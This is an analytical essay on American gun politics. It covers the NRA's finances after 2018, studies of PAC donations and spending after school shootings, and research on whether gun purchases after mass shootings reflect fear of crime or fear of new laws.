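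Goss cites a 1987 poll in which 9 percent of Americans said they cared enough about gun control to take a personal part in a movement for it, and 10 percent said the same about opposing it. Yet far more people on the gun-rights side actually took part. Goss concludes that gun-control supporters lacked organizations that gave them something to do, not that they cared less, as many people assume. Her evidence does not fully rule out weaker commitment, because it is easy to tell a pollster that one would join.

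Her own explanation starts with what people give up and gain by taking part. A movement needs patrons to fund it before it has members, and gun-control leaders struggled to find them. Tax law discourages charitable foundations from funding political advocacy. The big women's associations, which had once lent their members to such causes, had turned to women's rights by the 1970s. Gun-rights groups also won laws that kept sympathetic government agencies from helping. Gun-control leaders then made things harder for themselves by presenting gun control as crime policy, which made it a matter for police chiefs and experts, and by pressing for ambitious national laws when small local victories might have shown volunteers that their work was effective.

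In the December 2012 brief *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, Goss adds that gun-control groups had no equivalent of the NRA's magazines, shooting facilities and social events. She thought protecting children was the most promising appeal. Of nearly 50 gun-control groups that activists started in the 1990s, 60 percent were a direct response to a shooting involving young people.

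Later events closely matched her diagnosis. Bloomberg became the patron. In December 2013 his group merged with Moms Demand Action, which Shannon Watts had founded right after Sandy Hook and which appealed to parents as parents. The merged organization, Everytown, turned from Congress to state legislatures and companies. It asked Target, Chipotle and others to keep openly carried guns out of their stores. Laschever reports that Everytown declared no volunteers in its 2013 tax filing and 1,026,272 in its 2014 filing. The tax form allows estimates, and a million active volunteers within a year is hard to believe, so the figure may include people who did little more than sign up.

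The Parkland shooting in 2018 brought student survivors into the gun-control movement, whose earlier campaigns had mostly lacked students. The surveys Goss and Lacombe collected suggest that by then gun-control supporters were contacting officials more often than their opponents were. Everytown's rise still depended heavily on one rich man's money, which provides a different kind of stability from the dues of millions of members.

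### The NRA after 2018

Dues to gun organizations can also fall. *NRA Tax Filings Reveal Sixth Straight Year of Declining Revenue*, published by Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, attributes the decline to legal expenses and a collapse in membership. It reports that revenue fell even in 2024, an election year.

The NRA's leadership was largely responsible for the legal expenses. In 2020 New York's attorney general, a Democrat, sued to dissolve the organization, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. The NRA, which saw the suit as a political attack, filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and said it would move its legal home there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in May, finding that the NRA had filed to gain an advantage over the attorney general rather than for protection from its creditors. In February 2024 a New York jury found that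 LaPierre had misspent the NRA's money. A judge later barred him from serving as an NRA officer or director for ten years (The Washington Times, 2026).

The NRA's income from dues fell by 25.7 percent in 2023 and by another 16.3 percent in 2024, to $51.7 million, according to The Reload (2025), a news outlet that covers gun politics. These percentages imply dues of about $83 million in 2022. The NRA sold almost $40 million of investments in 2024 to pay its bills.

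The number of remaining members is harder to determine. Scripps News' *NRA cuts spending, staff as it prepares for midterms* notes that the NRA used to claim five million. *NRA 2.0 Transformations*, a column by the NRA's president in American Rifleman, puts the cheapest annual membership at $35. Five million members paying that much would bring in $175 million, more than three times the dues of 2024. Life members who paid decades ago could explain part of the gap, but most of the five million would have to be life members for the old figure to still be accurate.

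The 2023 drop is hard to explain if threats simply mobilize gun owners. The NRA's dues revenue fell by a quarter after the Uvalde shooting and the 2022 law. Perhaps gun owners relaxed once the law had passed and Republicans had taken the House. Or they may have felt threatened but not trusted the NRA with their money.

The decline has since slowed. The Reload's *NRA Slashed Legal Costs, Stalled Decline Despite Continued Member Dues Drop* (2026) reports that dues fell 7.2 percent in 2025, while the combined net assets of the NRA and six related legal entities grew 13.7 percent. The NRA still furloughed dozens of staff before the 2026 midterm elections.

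### Did the coalition outlast the NRA?

Gun-control leaders say the NRA's power is gone and nobody has replaced it. Adam Skaggs of the Giffords Law Center, quoted in NOTUS's *The NRA Is Selling Off Its Investments to Make Ends Meet*, called it "a shadow of its former self". Giffords' *The Gun Lobby's Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026) makes a similar claim about the NRA's rivals. Gun Owners of America and the National Association for Gun Rights had praised Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky as their best ally in Congress. When he faced a primary challenger, Giffords says, gun-rights groups sent some texts and emails and gave him $2,000, and he lost. They had also promised to punish Senator John Cornyn of Texas for his part in the 2022 law, but they ran no advertisements against him.

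This is good evidence that the rival groups spent little, but weaker evidence that gun owners have stopped mattering in elections. Donald Trump backed Massie's opponent, which gave many voters who liked Massie's record on guns a strong reason to vote against him. Giffords also wrote the piece to persuade Republican officials that they could safely ignore the gun lobby.

NRA leaders say the organization is rebuilding. In its report on 2025, the NRA counted 5,000 affiliated clubs representing nearly one million of its members, and 13,000 certified instructors. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in The Reload's *Have the NRA's Finances Turned a Corner* (2025) that the NRA was still declining, but more slowly. The Reload describes the NRA as still by far the nation's largest gun group, which suggests that no rival has replaced it.

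Support for the NRA reaches well beyond its membership. In *Approval of the National Rifle Association and political violence*, Wintemute, Li and colleagues (2026) report a national survey in which 27 percent of the adults who rated the NRA approved of it strongly or very strongly. Only half of those who approved this strongly owned a gun. The survey ran from May 13 to June 2, 2022, and the Uvalde attack happened during that period. Wintemute and colleagues think the NRA can probably still mobilize large numbers of people, but their survey measured approval, not whether anyone would join, write letters or give money.

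The gun-rights coalition has kept much of its public support but lost a good part of its organized strength. That loss may matter less than it once did. Goss observed that by 2012 gun owners had become a critical constituency in the Republican Party. A senator who fears his primary voters can vote against a gun bill without a call from the NRA. That pressure has limits, since fifteen Republican senators voted for the 2022 gun law. We can't tell from falling dues whether the people who left the NRA joined Gun Owners of America, or stopped paying any organization and kept voting as before.

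## Donations and campaign money after school shootings

Campaign money is easier to trace than membership dues because a federal PAC must report its larger donors and its spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Researchers can therefore check whether donations or spending changed after an attack. Three recent studies do this, and their results appear to conflict. Tobias Roemer found that a school shooting increases donations to the NRA's PAC from the surrounding county for years. Tyler Reny and colleagues found that the average mass shooting does not increase donations to it nationally. Eric Baldwin, Takuma Iwasaki and John Donohue found that PACs on both sides of the gun debate spend more after a fatal school shooting, but only in close races for the House of Representatives.

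Public records identify only some of the people who give to gun organizations. A PAC must name a donor only once that person has given it more than $200 in a year. It reports smaller gifts as a lump sum, without names, places or dates. Gun organizations also raise money through nonprofit arms that don't publish their donors, and Reny and colleagues think these probably take in the vast majority of what people give after a mass shooting. Research on PAC donors therefore covers a small and fairly committed share of the people who gave.

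### Counties that had a school shooting

*School Shootings Increase NRA Donations* (Roemer, 2023) uses about 225,000 donations to compare counties that had a school shooting with counties that did not. The study covered 131 school shootings between 2000 and 2022, according to Wadman's news report for Science, *NRA donations spike in counties that have experienced school shootings* (2023). Wadman reports that in the affected counties, donations to the NRA's PAC rose by an average of $970 a year for four years, and the number of donors grew by up to 40 percent. Roemer found no similar increase for gun-control groups. The Washington Examiner's *School shootings create 'durable' spike in support and donations to NRA groups* puts the average rise in money at 30 percent. If $970 is 30 percent, affected counties had been giving the PAC about $3,200 a year on average.

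The reaction lasted four years, a period that includes two House elections, whereas news coverage of a shooting usually fades within weeks. Some residents seem to have become regular donors.

The reason for the donations is less clear. Roemer's explanation, as Wadman summarizes it, is that a nearby shooting makes the threat of gun control more real to residents. John Lott, who heads the Crime Prevention Research Center and is a prominent critic of gun control, told the Washington Examiner he was not surprised that people care more about safeguarding their ability to protect themselves when the danger is greater. Donation records don't show whether donors feared only a new law or also feared more violence. Gifts to a PAC fund election spending, which fits fear of a law a little better, but someone frightened by crime might also give to influence elections.

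### The whole country, day by day

Reny and colleagues tested whether national donations jumped on the day of a shooting. Their full study covers 44 shootings, but their donation records run only from 2013 to 2020, and they report donation estimates for 15 heavily publicized shootings. They counted gifts to the NRA's PAC and Giffords PAC, the largest gun-rights and gun-control PACs that raised money throughout that period.

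The number of gifts to the NRA's PAC rose slightly after nine of the 15 shootings, and the amount of money rose after one. Averaged over the shootings, both effects were close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Giffords PAC received more money after five of the shootings and more gifts after seven. After the most heavily covered attacks, it received more money on average but not more gifts, which suggests that existing supporters gave larger sums.

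They also compared the number of gifts to the two PACs. For eight shootings, they found no clear difference. Giffords PAC gained more gifts after the attacks in San Bernardino, Pittsburgh and Thousand Oaks, and the NRA's PAC gained more after Isla Vista, Charleston, Parkland and Santa Fe High School in Texas. Parkland and Santa Fe were both high-school shootings, which is consistent with Roemer's result, but two cases are weak evidence.

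Petition signing rose only on the gun-control side, but the petitions on the two sides are not closely comparable. The three gun-control petitions that Reny and colleagues obtained had about 758,000 American signatures in total, and the two gun-rights petitions had about 42,000. A Parkland survivor, a physician and a Walmart employee started the gun-control petitions soon after the attacks in Parkland, Las Vegas and El Paso. The larger gun-rights petition asked Maryland's governor for looser rules on carrying guns. It closed in December 2017, eight weeks before Parkland, so nobody could have signed it in response to that shooting.

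Reny and colleagues considered the objection that gun-rights supporters don't express themselves through petitions and PAC gifts, but cited surveys in which these supporters were more likely than gun-control supporters to say they had given money to a gun organization. That makes the flat PAC figures more surprising, but they have at least two possible explanations. Gun-rights supporters may give steadily, whether or not a shooting is in the news, or the extra money may go somewhere that PAC records don't cover. Federal law allows the NRA to solicit PAC money only from its own members, so a gun owner outside the NRA who wanted to react would more naturally have joined and paid dues.

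### The two results in dollars

Roemer's county effect is easier to reconcile with the lack of a national jump when it is expressed in dollars rather than percentages. An extra $970 a year for four years comes to $3,880 per county.

In January 2018 the NRA's PAC raised about $248,000. In February, the month of the Parkland shooting, it raised about $779,000. The difference is $531,000, or as much as the four-year effect in 137 counties:

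531,000 ÷ 3,880 ≈ 137

Roemer studied 131 shootings. If each had the average effect, together they brought the PAC roughly $508,000 over more than two decades, slightly less than donations rose nationally in one month of 2018.

Each method would largely miss what the other measures. One county's extra $970 a year is $2.66 a day, too little to find in a national daily series when the PAC was raising about $8,000 a day in January 2018. Spread over the country's roughly 3,100 counties, the February rise is about $170 per county. It would appear in counties with and without a school shooting, so Roemer's comparison would miss it.

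The monthly totals probably understate how sharply giving changed after Parkland, because the attack came on February 14. If the PAC kept raising $8,000 a day for the first 13 days of February, it raised $675,000 in the remaining 15 days, or $45,000 a day, more than five times the January rate. Some of the increase could be the usual growth of an election year, or the result of appeals the NRA had already planned.

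A reaction this large seems at odds with the finding that the dollars given to the PAC jumped after only one of 15 shootings. Small gifts may explain part of the difference. If 10,000 people had each sent $50, the PAC's monthly total would have risen by $500,000, but the gifts would not appear in itemized records unless the donors had passed the $200 threshold. A daily study can't use the monthly lump sum of small gifts because it doesn't show which day each gift arrived. Roemer's $970 probably leaves out most small gifts too. Still, Parkland drew unusual attention, so February 2018 should not be taken as typical of the months after mass shootings.

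### What the PACs did with their money

Roemer and Reny both studied people's donations to PACs, while Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025), in *Financial Firepower*, studied PAC spending on candidates. A PAC can spend more in a district without receiving more donations, by moving money from elsewhere or drawing down its savings. The results in *Financial Firepower* are therefore evidence of how PACs choose races, and only indirectly of what gun owners do.

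The 2025 working paper covered only gun-rights PACs, 27 in all, including those of the NRA, Gun Owners of America, several state rifle associations, and the gun makers Remington and Smith & Wesson. Baldwin and colleagues matched these PACs' contributions to House races from 2000 to 2024 with 503 fatal school shootings. They combined direct donations, which federal law caps at $5,000 per candidate per election, with independent expenditures, which have no cap but can't be coordinated with a candidate. They treated a district as affected for 24 months after a shooting.

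In close districts, where the last House race had a margin of five points or less, spending by gun-rights PACs rose by 30.2 percent after a fatal school shooting. Other versions of the analysis gave increases of about 15 to 41 percent. Affected and unaffected close districts followed similar trends before a shooting, which supports the view that the shootings caused the difference.

The effect depends on the main analysis counting only contributions of $10,000 or more in close districts, which make up about 6 percent of House races. When Baldwin and colleagues included every district and every contribution, the estimate was almost exactly zero. They argue that small contributions are routine, while large ones show a deliberate decision to help a candidate quickly. That is reasonable, and a PAC has little reason to spend in a race its side is sure to win or lose. But the 30 percent increase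 applies to large contributions in a few races, not to gun-rights spending in general.

They also found no significant change in spending on races for the Senate, governor or state attorney general. So the extra money in close House districts can't do much to explain why gun bills stall in the Senate.

Most of the shootings in the data were not mass shootings. The 503 incidents killed 662 people, about 1.3 each. PAC spending rose by 40 percent after shootings with exactly one death and showed no clear change after shootings with two or more, although there were too few of the latter for a reliable estimate. Tests using three separate databases of mass shootings also found no effect. If PACs were responding to the danger of a new federal law, spending would probably rise most after the deadliest attacks, because those draw the most attention. The pattern looks more like a response to local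 trouble in a particular race. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that school shootings are especially dangerous for gun-rights groups because they lead to calls for regulation, whereas fear of ordinary crime can encourage people to buy guns.

### Adding the gun-control PACs

The 2025 paper called the spending "strategic insulation", meaning that gun-rights PACs protect candidates from voters who are angry about a shooting. Within weeks, *New Lows in Gun Violence 'Research'* (2025), published by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, pointed out that Baldwin and his co-authors had not examined gun-control PACs in the same districts. It said Everytown, Giffords and Brady were probably raising their spending too. This was a strong criticism, since nobody can tell from one side's spending whether money tilted a race.

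By September 2025, Stanford Law School's *Guns, Money, and Mass Shootings* (2025), an account of a podcast with Donohue and Baldwin, described PACs on both sides putting large amounts of money into close districts. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026), the version of the study published in February, reports that contributions after a fatal school shooting rose by 31 percent from gun-rights PACs and by 20 percent from gun-control PACs. The increases again appeared in close districts, and neither side's contributions changed significantly after nonfatal school shootings or mass shootings.

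Adding the gun-control PACs barely changed the gun-rights estimate, but Baldwin and colleagues now conclude that the two surges offset each other, with no measurable effect on elections. They still argue that campaign money weakens democratic accountability by blunting the pressure voters would otherwise put on Congress. This argument is harder to defend than it was when the paper covered only one side. If the surges cancel out, election results should be about the same as they would have been without either, and a candidate who ignored public anger is no safer than before. Perhaps voters would not have punished those candidates anyway. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that it did not test whether the money changed how anyone voted in Congress.

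In Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck*, Iwasaki says that gun-control PACs began matching the speed and precision of gun-rights PACs only after the Parkland shooting in 2018. The 20 percent average therefore combines years of little or no reaction with a stronger recent reaction. For most of the 25 years, gun-rights PACs had the better-organized response, and they also had the advantage in membership and revenue.

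*The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that corporate PACs cut their contributions to Republican candidates by 70.3 percent after fatal school shootings, with larger cuts among firms more exposed to consumers. Contributions recovered once public attention faded, so the PACs seem to have been avoiding embarrassment. A Republican in a close race may therefore lose some corporate support just as gun-rights PACs step in.

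### How much money is 2,820 percent?

When a shooting happened within two months of Election Day, contributions from gun-rights PACs rose by 2,820 percent and those from gun-control PACs by 917 percent, according to the published article. Large percentages can come from small starting amounts. If gun-rights PACs would normally have put $1,000 into a race that month, a rise of 2,820 percent brings the total to $29,200. That is small next to the millions of dollars that candidates and outside groups often spend on a close House race.

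The percentages also don't show which side spent more. If gun-control PACs started from $5,000, a 917 percent increase would bring their spending to $50,850, compared with $29,200 on the other side.

The problem is worse if the usual amount is zero. Baldwin and colleagues measured the logarithm of contributions, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers often add one dollar to every month's total to avoid this, but the 2025 paper does not explain how months without a contribution were treated. Its main estimates, a rise of 0.264 in the logarithm of dollars and about 0.026 more contributions per district each month, suggest that there were many such months.

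Take 1,000 months in close districts in which gun-rights PACs spent nothing. Now suppose that they spend $25,000 in 26 of those months and still nothing in the other 974. With one dollar added, the logarithm of $25,000 is about 10.13, and the average over all the months is:

(26 × 10.13 + 974 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 0.263

The usual conversion turns 0.263 into a 30 percent increase, since e^0.263 is about 1.30. But the PACs went from spending nothing to spending an average of $650 per district each month, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 30 percent figure also depends on the unit. If the researcher had recorded the same spending in thousands of dollars before adding one and taking the log, the increase would be about 9 percent.

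In this example, spending $25,000 in one month out of three, or about $8,300 a month on average, would produce a rise of about 2,820 percent. The example shows how little money could produce a percentage that large. It does not estimate what the PACs spent, because the published article may have treated months without spending differently, and the real spending may have come in fewer and larger amounts.

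The largest figures are based on few districts. The 2025 analysis compared 268 affected district-months, equivalent to about eleven districts followed for 24 months each, with 7,510 unaffected ones. Shootings just before an election account for a small part of the affected district-months. The 2025 version estimated that contributions from gun-rights PACs rose 1,730 percent within two months of an election, with a margin of error from roughly 600 to 4,700 percent. The later estimate of 2,820 percent is well within that range. The evidence that PACs respond more strongly near an election is fairly good, but the size of the response is very uncertain.

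### What can be reconciled

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results rarely contradict each other.

| | Roemer | Reny and colleagues | Baldwin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Gifts to the NRA's PAC | Gifts to the PACs of the NRA and Giffords | Contributions by PACs on both sides for House candidates |
| Place | Counties with and without a school shooting | The whole country | House districts with and without a fatal school shooting |
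| Years | 2000–2022 | 2013–2020 | 2000–2024 |
| Events | 131 school shootings | 15 heavily publicized mass shootings | Fatal school shootings, most with one death |
| Time scale | Four years | A jump on the day | Two years |
| Gun-rights result | About 30% more money | No average rise | 31% more in close districts |
| Gun-control result | No similar rise | More money on average after the most publicized attacks, but not more gifts | 20% more in close districts |

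The gun-control results seem to conflict most. Roemer found no rise in donations in the affected counties, while the other studies found that a gun-control PAC raised more money nationally or that such PACs spent more in close districts. These results are compatible if gun-control supporters donate after shootings wherever they live. A parent in Seattle who gives to Giffords PAC after a shooting in Texas adds to the national total but not to the Texas county's, and the PAC can spend her money in a close district elsewhere. Gun-control PACs also did not begin to respond strongly until 2018, near the end of the period Roemer studied.

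On the gun-rights side, a shooting seems to create a small group of lasting donors near the attack, and PACs direct large sums to the few House races where the money might matter. Donations can also surge nationally, as they did after Parkland, but most heavily publicized shootings don't produce a surge that appears in the NRA PAC's itemized records. Reny and colleagues found similar effects on giving inside and outside the state where a shooting happened. This doesn't necessarily contradict Roemer, because a county's extra $970 a year would be nearly as hard to find in a state's total as in the nation's.

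The evidence shows, at most, that school shootings bring the gun-rights coalition some additional campaign money. Nobody has measured small gifts or gifts to nonprofit arms, which matter most. The gun-control coalition also gains money, sometimes more than the gun-rights coalition does.

### Is this anything more than ordinary politics?

Gun-rights writers mostly accept the finding that gun-rights PACs spend more after school shootings, but they object to the researchers' interpretation. The College Fix's *Stanford study* mocked the researchers for being shocked that a political action group does what it is meant to do. Bearing Arms also found it unsurprising that gun-rights groups support candidates where gun control might be a top issue for voters. When the published version of the study appeared, Bearing Arms' *What PAC Donations Following Mass Killings Do in Following Election* (2026)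 emphasized that both sides spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. On this view, people who expect an attack on their rights are entitled to pool their money to defend candidates who agree with them, just as supporters of gun control do.

*The Gun Lobby Spends Big to Stop Reforms After Mass Shootings*, from the gun-control group Giffords, argues that donations after shootings are presumably meant to discourage politicians from supporting gun-safety reforms. Campaign finance records don't show donors' motives, but they do show who received the money, which would help test this claim. Extra money for candidates who had always opposed gun control would be ordinary support for allies. The claim would be more plausible if the money went to wavering legislators. Baldwin and colleagues added up contributions by district, so their main results can't show which kind of candidate received the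 extra money.

PAC giving seems easier to defend as ordinary political participation for Roemer's donors than for the PACs in the House races. People who live near a school shooting and give the NRA's PAC a few hundred dollars are taking part in politics in a way that campaign law provides for. Independent expenditures of $10,000 or more by PACs, including those of gun manufacturers, are also legal, but a small number of officials and executives decide to make them.

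## Gun purchases after mass shootings

Gun owners who never join an organization or give to a PAC can still react to a mass shooting by buying another gun. This reaction may not be political, because they may be worried about crime rather than new gun laws. Researchers agree that sales jumped after Sandy Hook, but they disagree about how often other shootings raise sales and which of these fears motivates buyers.

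### What a background check counts

The United States has no national record of gun sales, so most researchers instead use the monthly number of federal background checks on would-be buyers. The FBI has published this number for each state since late 1998. For each check, a licensed dealer sends in the customer's details, and officials look for a criminal conviction or anything else that bars the customer from buying a gun.

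The count covers background checks on people, so it can differ a good deal from the number of guns sold. Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Handgun Acquisitions in California After Two Mass Shootings* that one check can cover several guns, and that some states also check permit holders who are not buying anything. Many private sales involve no federal check, and the paper cites estimates that such sales make up as much as 40 percent of all acquisitions. The FBI must also destroy its records of approved buyers, so the count can't show who bought a gun or whether the buyer already had one.

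These gaps matter most if gun owners stockpile. Suppose 100 customers pass a background check in an ordinary month and buy one gun each. After a shooting, 120 customers pass, and 30 of them buy three guns each because they expect a ban, while the rest buy one. The number of checks rises by 20 percent, but sales rise by 80 percent, from 100 guns to 180.

The number of background checks still tracks large national swings in gun purchases well. Pak (2022), in *The Effects of Mass Shootings on Gun Sales*, cites research in which checks accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in the national gun supply from 1999 to 2012.

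### How often sales rise

In the best-known estimate, *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, the economists Levine and McKnight calculate that Americans bought three million more guns than expected between December 2012, when the Sandy Hook school shooting took place, and April 2013. That is by far the largest spike since the count began. *Catch-22?*, their summary of the research for EconoFact, puts the rise after the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, at 1.7 million guns. The other increases they found were smaller, and none followed a mass shooting. Americans bought about 500,000 extra guns around Barack Obama's election in 2008 and 400,000 after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Levine and McKnight found no comparable rise after Columbine, Virginia Tech, the Aurora cinema shooting, or the 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, in which 49 people died.

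Liu and Wiebe (2019), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events*, looked for smaller effects. They took 124 shootings between November 1998 and April 2016 that each killed or injured at least five people, and compared the national count of background checks with a forecast based on its earlier trend and seasonal pattern. They did this for all gun-related checks, handgun checks, and long-gun checks (rifles and shotguns). Checks rose in at least one category after 26 shootings (21 percent) and fell in at least one after 22. The odds of a rise in handgun checks were about five times as high after shootings with very heavy news coverage. Only ten shootings had that much coverage, so the margin of error is wide, from 1.3 to 21 times.

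Many of the smaller changes are probably noise. Liu and Wiebe counted any change with a p-value below 0.10, which about one in ten ordinary months would meet by chance. With three categories, up to 27 percent of ordinary months could show at least one change (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), though the true figure is lower because the categories tend to move together. They found changes after 39 percent of shootings. Because they analyzed whole months, low handgun checks in February 2016 counted as a fall after all seven shootings that month.

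Some of the falls came in the months after Sandy Hook, and Liu and Wiebe suggest that sales were returning to normal. Alternatively, people who would have bought a gun in June 2013 may have already bought it in January. If so, the three million extra guns overstate the lasting increase in the number of guns Americans own.

Estimates of how long a rise lasts also vary. In *Responding to violence with guns* (2015), the criminologist Lacey Wallace studied six shootings between 2000 and 2010 and found that background checks rose only after a delay. PsyPost interviewed her for *Study indicates mass shootings are associated with a spike in gun purchases*, which reports that the rise lasted three to four months. Pak estimates three to six months. In California, Studdert and colleagues found that handgun sales returned to their expected level within seven or eight weeks.

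### Fear of crime and fear of new laws

Gun sales might rise after a mass shooting because people feel less safe and want a gun for protection. They might also rise because people expect a ban and want to buy while they can, which would be a form of threat mobilization. A buyer can have both motives, but the two should lead to purchases at different times, in different places and of different guns.

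The timing of gun purchases after Sandy Hook suggests that fear of new laws drove them more than fear of violence. Americans bought more than 600,000 guns in the four days beginning December 19, 2012, when Obama announced a task force on gun violence. Those are busy shopping days anyway, but EconoFact also reports that Google searches for "buy gun" jumped a second time in the week of January 16, when Obama proposed legislation. Searches returned to normal after the Senate rejected the background-check bill on April 17. The vote made new federal restrictions less likely but gave people frightened by the shooting no reason to feel safer. After San Bernardino, sales got a second boost when Obama issued executive actions on guns in January 2016.

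Handgun sales in California have also spiked without a mass shooting. Studdert and colleagues found three prominent spikes, one after Sandy Hook, one after San Bernardino, and one in late 2014. They attribute the 2014 spike to a state law restricting sales of certain handguns from January 1, 2015.

The type of gun people buy is another clue to their motive. Someone afraid of crime is likely to want a handgun, while someone afraid of a ban is more likely to want a semiautomatic rifle such as the AR-15, the usual target of proposed bans. Liu and Wiebe separated the categories for this reason, and their estimates differ for the events after which all three categories rose.

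| Event | Extra handgun checks | Extra long-gun checks | Long guns per 100 handguns |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 68,000 | 66,000 | 97 |
| Obama's election, 2008 | 130,000 | 145,000 | 112 |
| Chardon High School, Ohio, February 2012 | 67,000 | 69,000 | 103 |
| Obama's re-election, 2012 | 69,000 | 133,000 | 192 |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 361,000 | 263,000 | 73 |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 344,000 | 136,000 | 39 |

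Long gun purchases rose more than handgun purchases after both elections, which gave no one a reason to fear a gunman. Handgun purchases rose much more after San Bernardino, where a couple attacked a staff gathering, while the rise after Sandy Hook was more mixed. The two rose about equally after the Chardon attack, which killed three people and may have had little to do with a national rise. This comparison is only suggestive, because handguns were taking a growing share of the market in those years anyway, and the 2012 election and Sandy Hook came too close together for the model to separate their effects cleanly.

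Demand for bump stocks followed the same logic on a smaller scale. Liu and Wiebe note that shops and distributors reported much higher demand for them after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which the gunman used them. EconoFact found no noticeable rise in gun sales, so people seem to have bought the one product that a new rule was likely to cover.

### Democratic and Republican presidents

If buyers fear new laws, they should react more when the president is likely to sign one. The economist Emilio Depetris-Chauvin tested a version of this that didn't involve a shooting. He compared gun demand in 2008 with Obama's chances of winning, as implied by betting market odds, and found that demand rose with those chances. Pak, who cites the study, puts the effect at about 21 to 32 percent. Sales fell after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, which people in the trade called the "Trump slump".

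Pak's working paper applies the same test to shootings. He used monthly checks in 49 states from 1999 to 2016 and 59 public mass shootings, and he allowed the effect of each death to depend on the president's party:

change in the logarithm of checks = −0.0006 × deaths + 0.0034 × deaths × D

D is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. For a shooting with ten deaths, the formula gives a rise of about 2.8 percent under a Democrat and a fall of 0.6 percent under a Republican, though the fall is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The governor's party made no difference, so buyers seem to have been thinking of the federal government, although states make most gun laws.

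The result probably depends on a few events. Obama was president during both of the shootings that Levine and McKnight connect with large surges, and the data end before Trump took office, so the Republican side is almost entirely George W. Bush's two terms. The formula also ties the reaction to the number of deaths, so it predicts a rise of about 15 percent after Orlando and 8 percent after Sandy Hook (where Pak counts 27 deaths, including the gunman's mother at home), but the surge came after Sandy Hook. Pak tried to check whether the deadliest attacks drove his results by leaving out the states where they happened. However, he had assigned each shooting's deaths to every state, so dropping Connecticut leaves Sandy Hook in the figures for every other state.

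Gun sales hardly changed after the Orlando shooting, although it was the deadliest attack in the data and a Democrat was president. The president's party alone therefore doesn't seem to explain when sales rise. Perhaps few people thought a Republican Congress would pass a gun law five months before an election. That would fit Meyer and Staggenborg's view that opponents react to the chance of a new law.

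Pak recommends that states take the lead on gun regulation, since state politics did not seem to set off stockpiling. California's rush to buy guns in late 2014 is a counterexample.

### News about gun control

In 2019, Maurizio Porfiri, an engineer at New York University, and his co-authors compared 69 mass shootings with the national count of background checks and with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They found that news about gun control helped predict background checks, while news about shootings did not. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* (Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín, 2020) repeated the analysis state by state with 87 shootings from 1999 to 2017.

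Their measure, transfer entropy, captures how much one series reduces the uncertainty about the next value of another:

transfer entropy = H(next month's checks | this month's checks) − H(next month's checks | this month's checks and news)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, so a coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. Suppose that next month's checks are equally likely to be high or low, whatever this month's were. That is one bit. Now suppose that the chance of high checks is 75 percent after a month with heavy gun-control news and 25 percent after a month with little. In either case the remaining uncertainty is:

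−0.75 × log₂(0.75) − 0.25 × log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.81

The news removed 0.19 bits of uncertainty. To test whether chance could produce a value this large, Porfiri and colleagues compared each result with 20,000 artificial series.

News about gun control predicted background checks on gun buyers, both in the 41 states with looser gun laws and in the seven with strict ones. In Texas and Michigan, the chance that checks would rise from below normal to above normal was zero without a surge in gun-control news and 50 percent after one. Mass shootings did not predict background checks, even in the states where they happened.

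This is decent evidence that fear of new laws motivates purchases, but weak evidence that fear of crime does not. The method uses one month to predict the next, so it would miss someone who bought a handgun a week after an attack. It also records only whether a month had a mass shooting, so Sandy Hook counts the same as an attack that few people outside the town heard about. Porfiri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say their results do not rule out self-protection as a motive, particularly in the strict states.

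### Buyers near the attack

The best evidence for fear of crime comes from San Bernardino. Studdert and colleagues had California's own records of every handgun transfer, which identify each buyer, and they estimated how many more handguns people acquired in the six weeks after a shooting than the earlier pattern predicted. Sales across the state were 53 percent above expectations after Sandy Hook and 41 percent above after San Bernardino. In and around San Bernardino they were 85 percent above after the local attack, against 35 percent in the rest of California. After Sandy Hook, on the other side of the country, the two areas had been nearly equal, at 50 and 46 percent. The difference-in-differences is 46 percentage points:

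(85 − 50) − (35 − 46) = 46

People in San Bernardino faced the same state and federal laws as other Californians, so fear of a ban can't easily explain why they bought so many more handguns.

Huang and Yang (2026), in *Friends and Firearms*, find a smaller version of this effect in counties that are far from a shooting but have many Facebook friendships with people near it. Visits to gun stores in those counties rose by about 1 to 1.9 percent in the following weeks. Having a friend near the scene probably makes an attack feel closer, but it does not make a federal ban more likely. The rise is small, though, and some visitors may not have bought a gun.

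Fear of crime therefore seems to raise handgun sales near an attack and probably adds to sales elsewhere. Fear of new laws better explains a national surge that lasts as long as the debate in Congress.

### New owners or stockpilers

Pak concludes that most of the extra guns went to people who already owned some. He had no data on buyers, so he inferred this from the share of suicides that involve a gun, a common stand-in for gun ownership. That share did not rise in a state after its first mass shooting. But if a shooting raises sales across the country, as Pak argues, comparing states before and after their own first shooting is a poor way to find new owners. Also, even if half of the three million extra guns after Sandy Hook had each gone to a household without one, ownership would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

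Studdert and colleagues used records of individual handgun buyers in California. After Sandy Hook, sales to people with no handgun purchase on record since 1995 were 72 percent above expectations, compared with 35 percent for repeat buyers. More than half of the extra handguns sold after each attack they studied went to these first-time buyers. Women's purchases rose by a larger percentage than men's, though men still bought far more.

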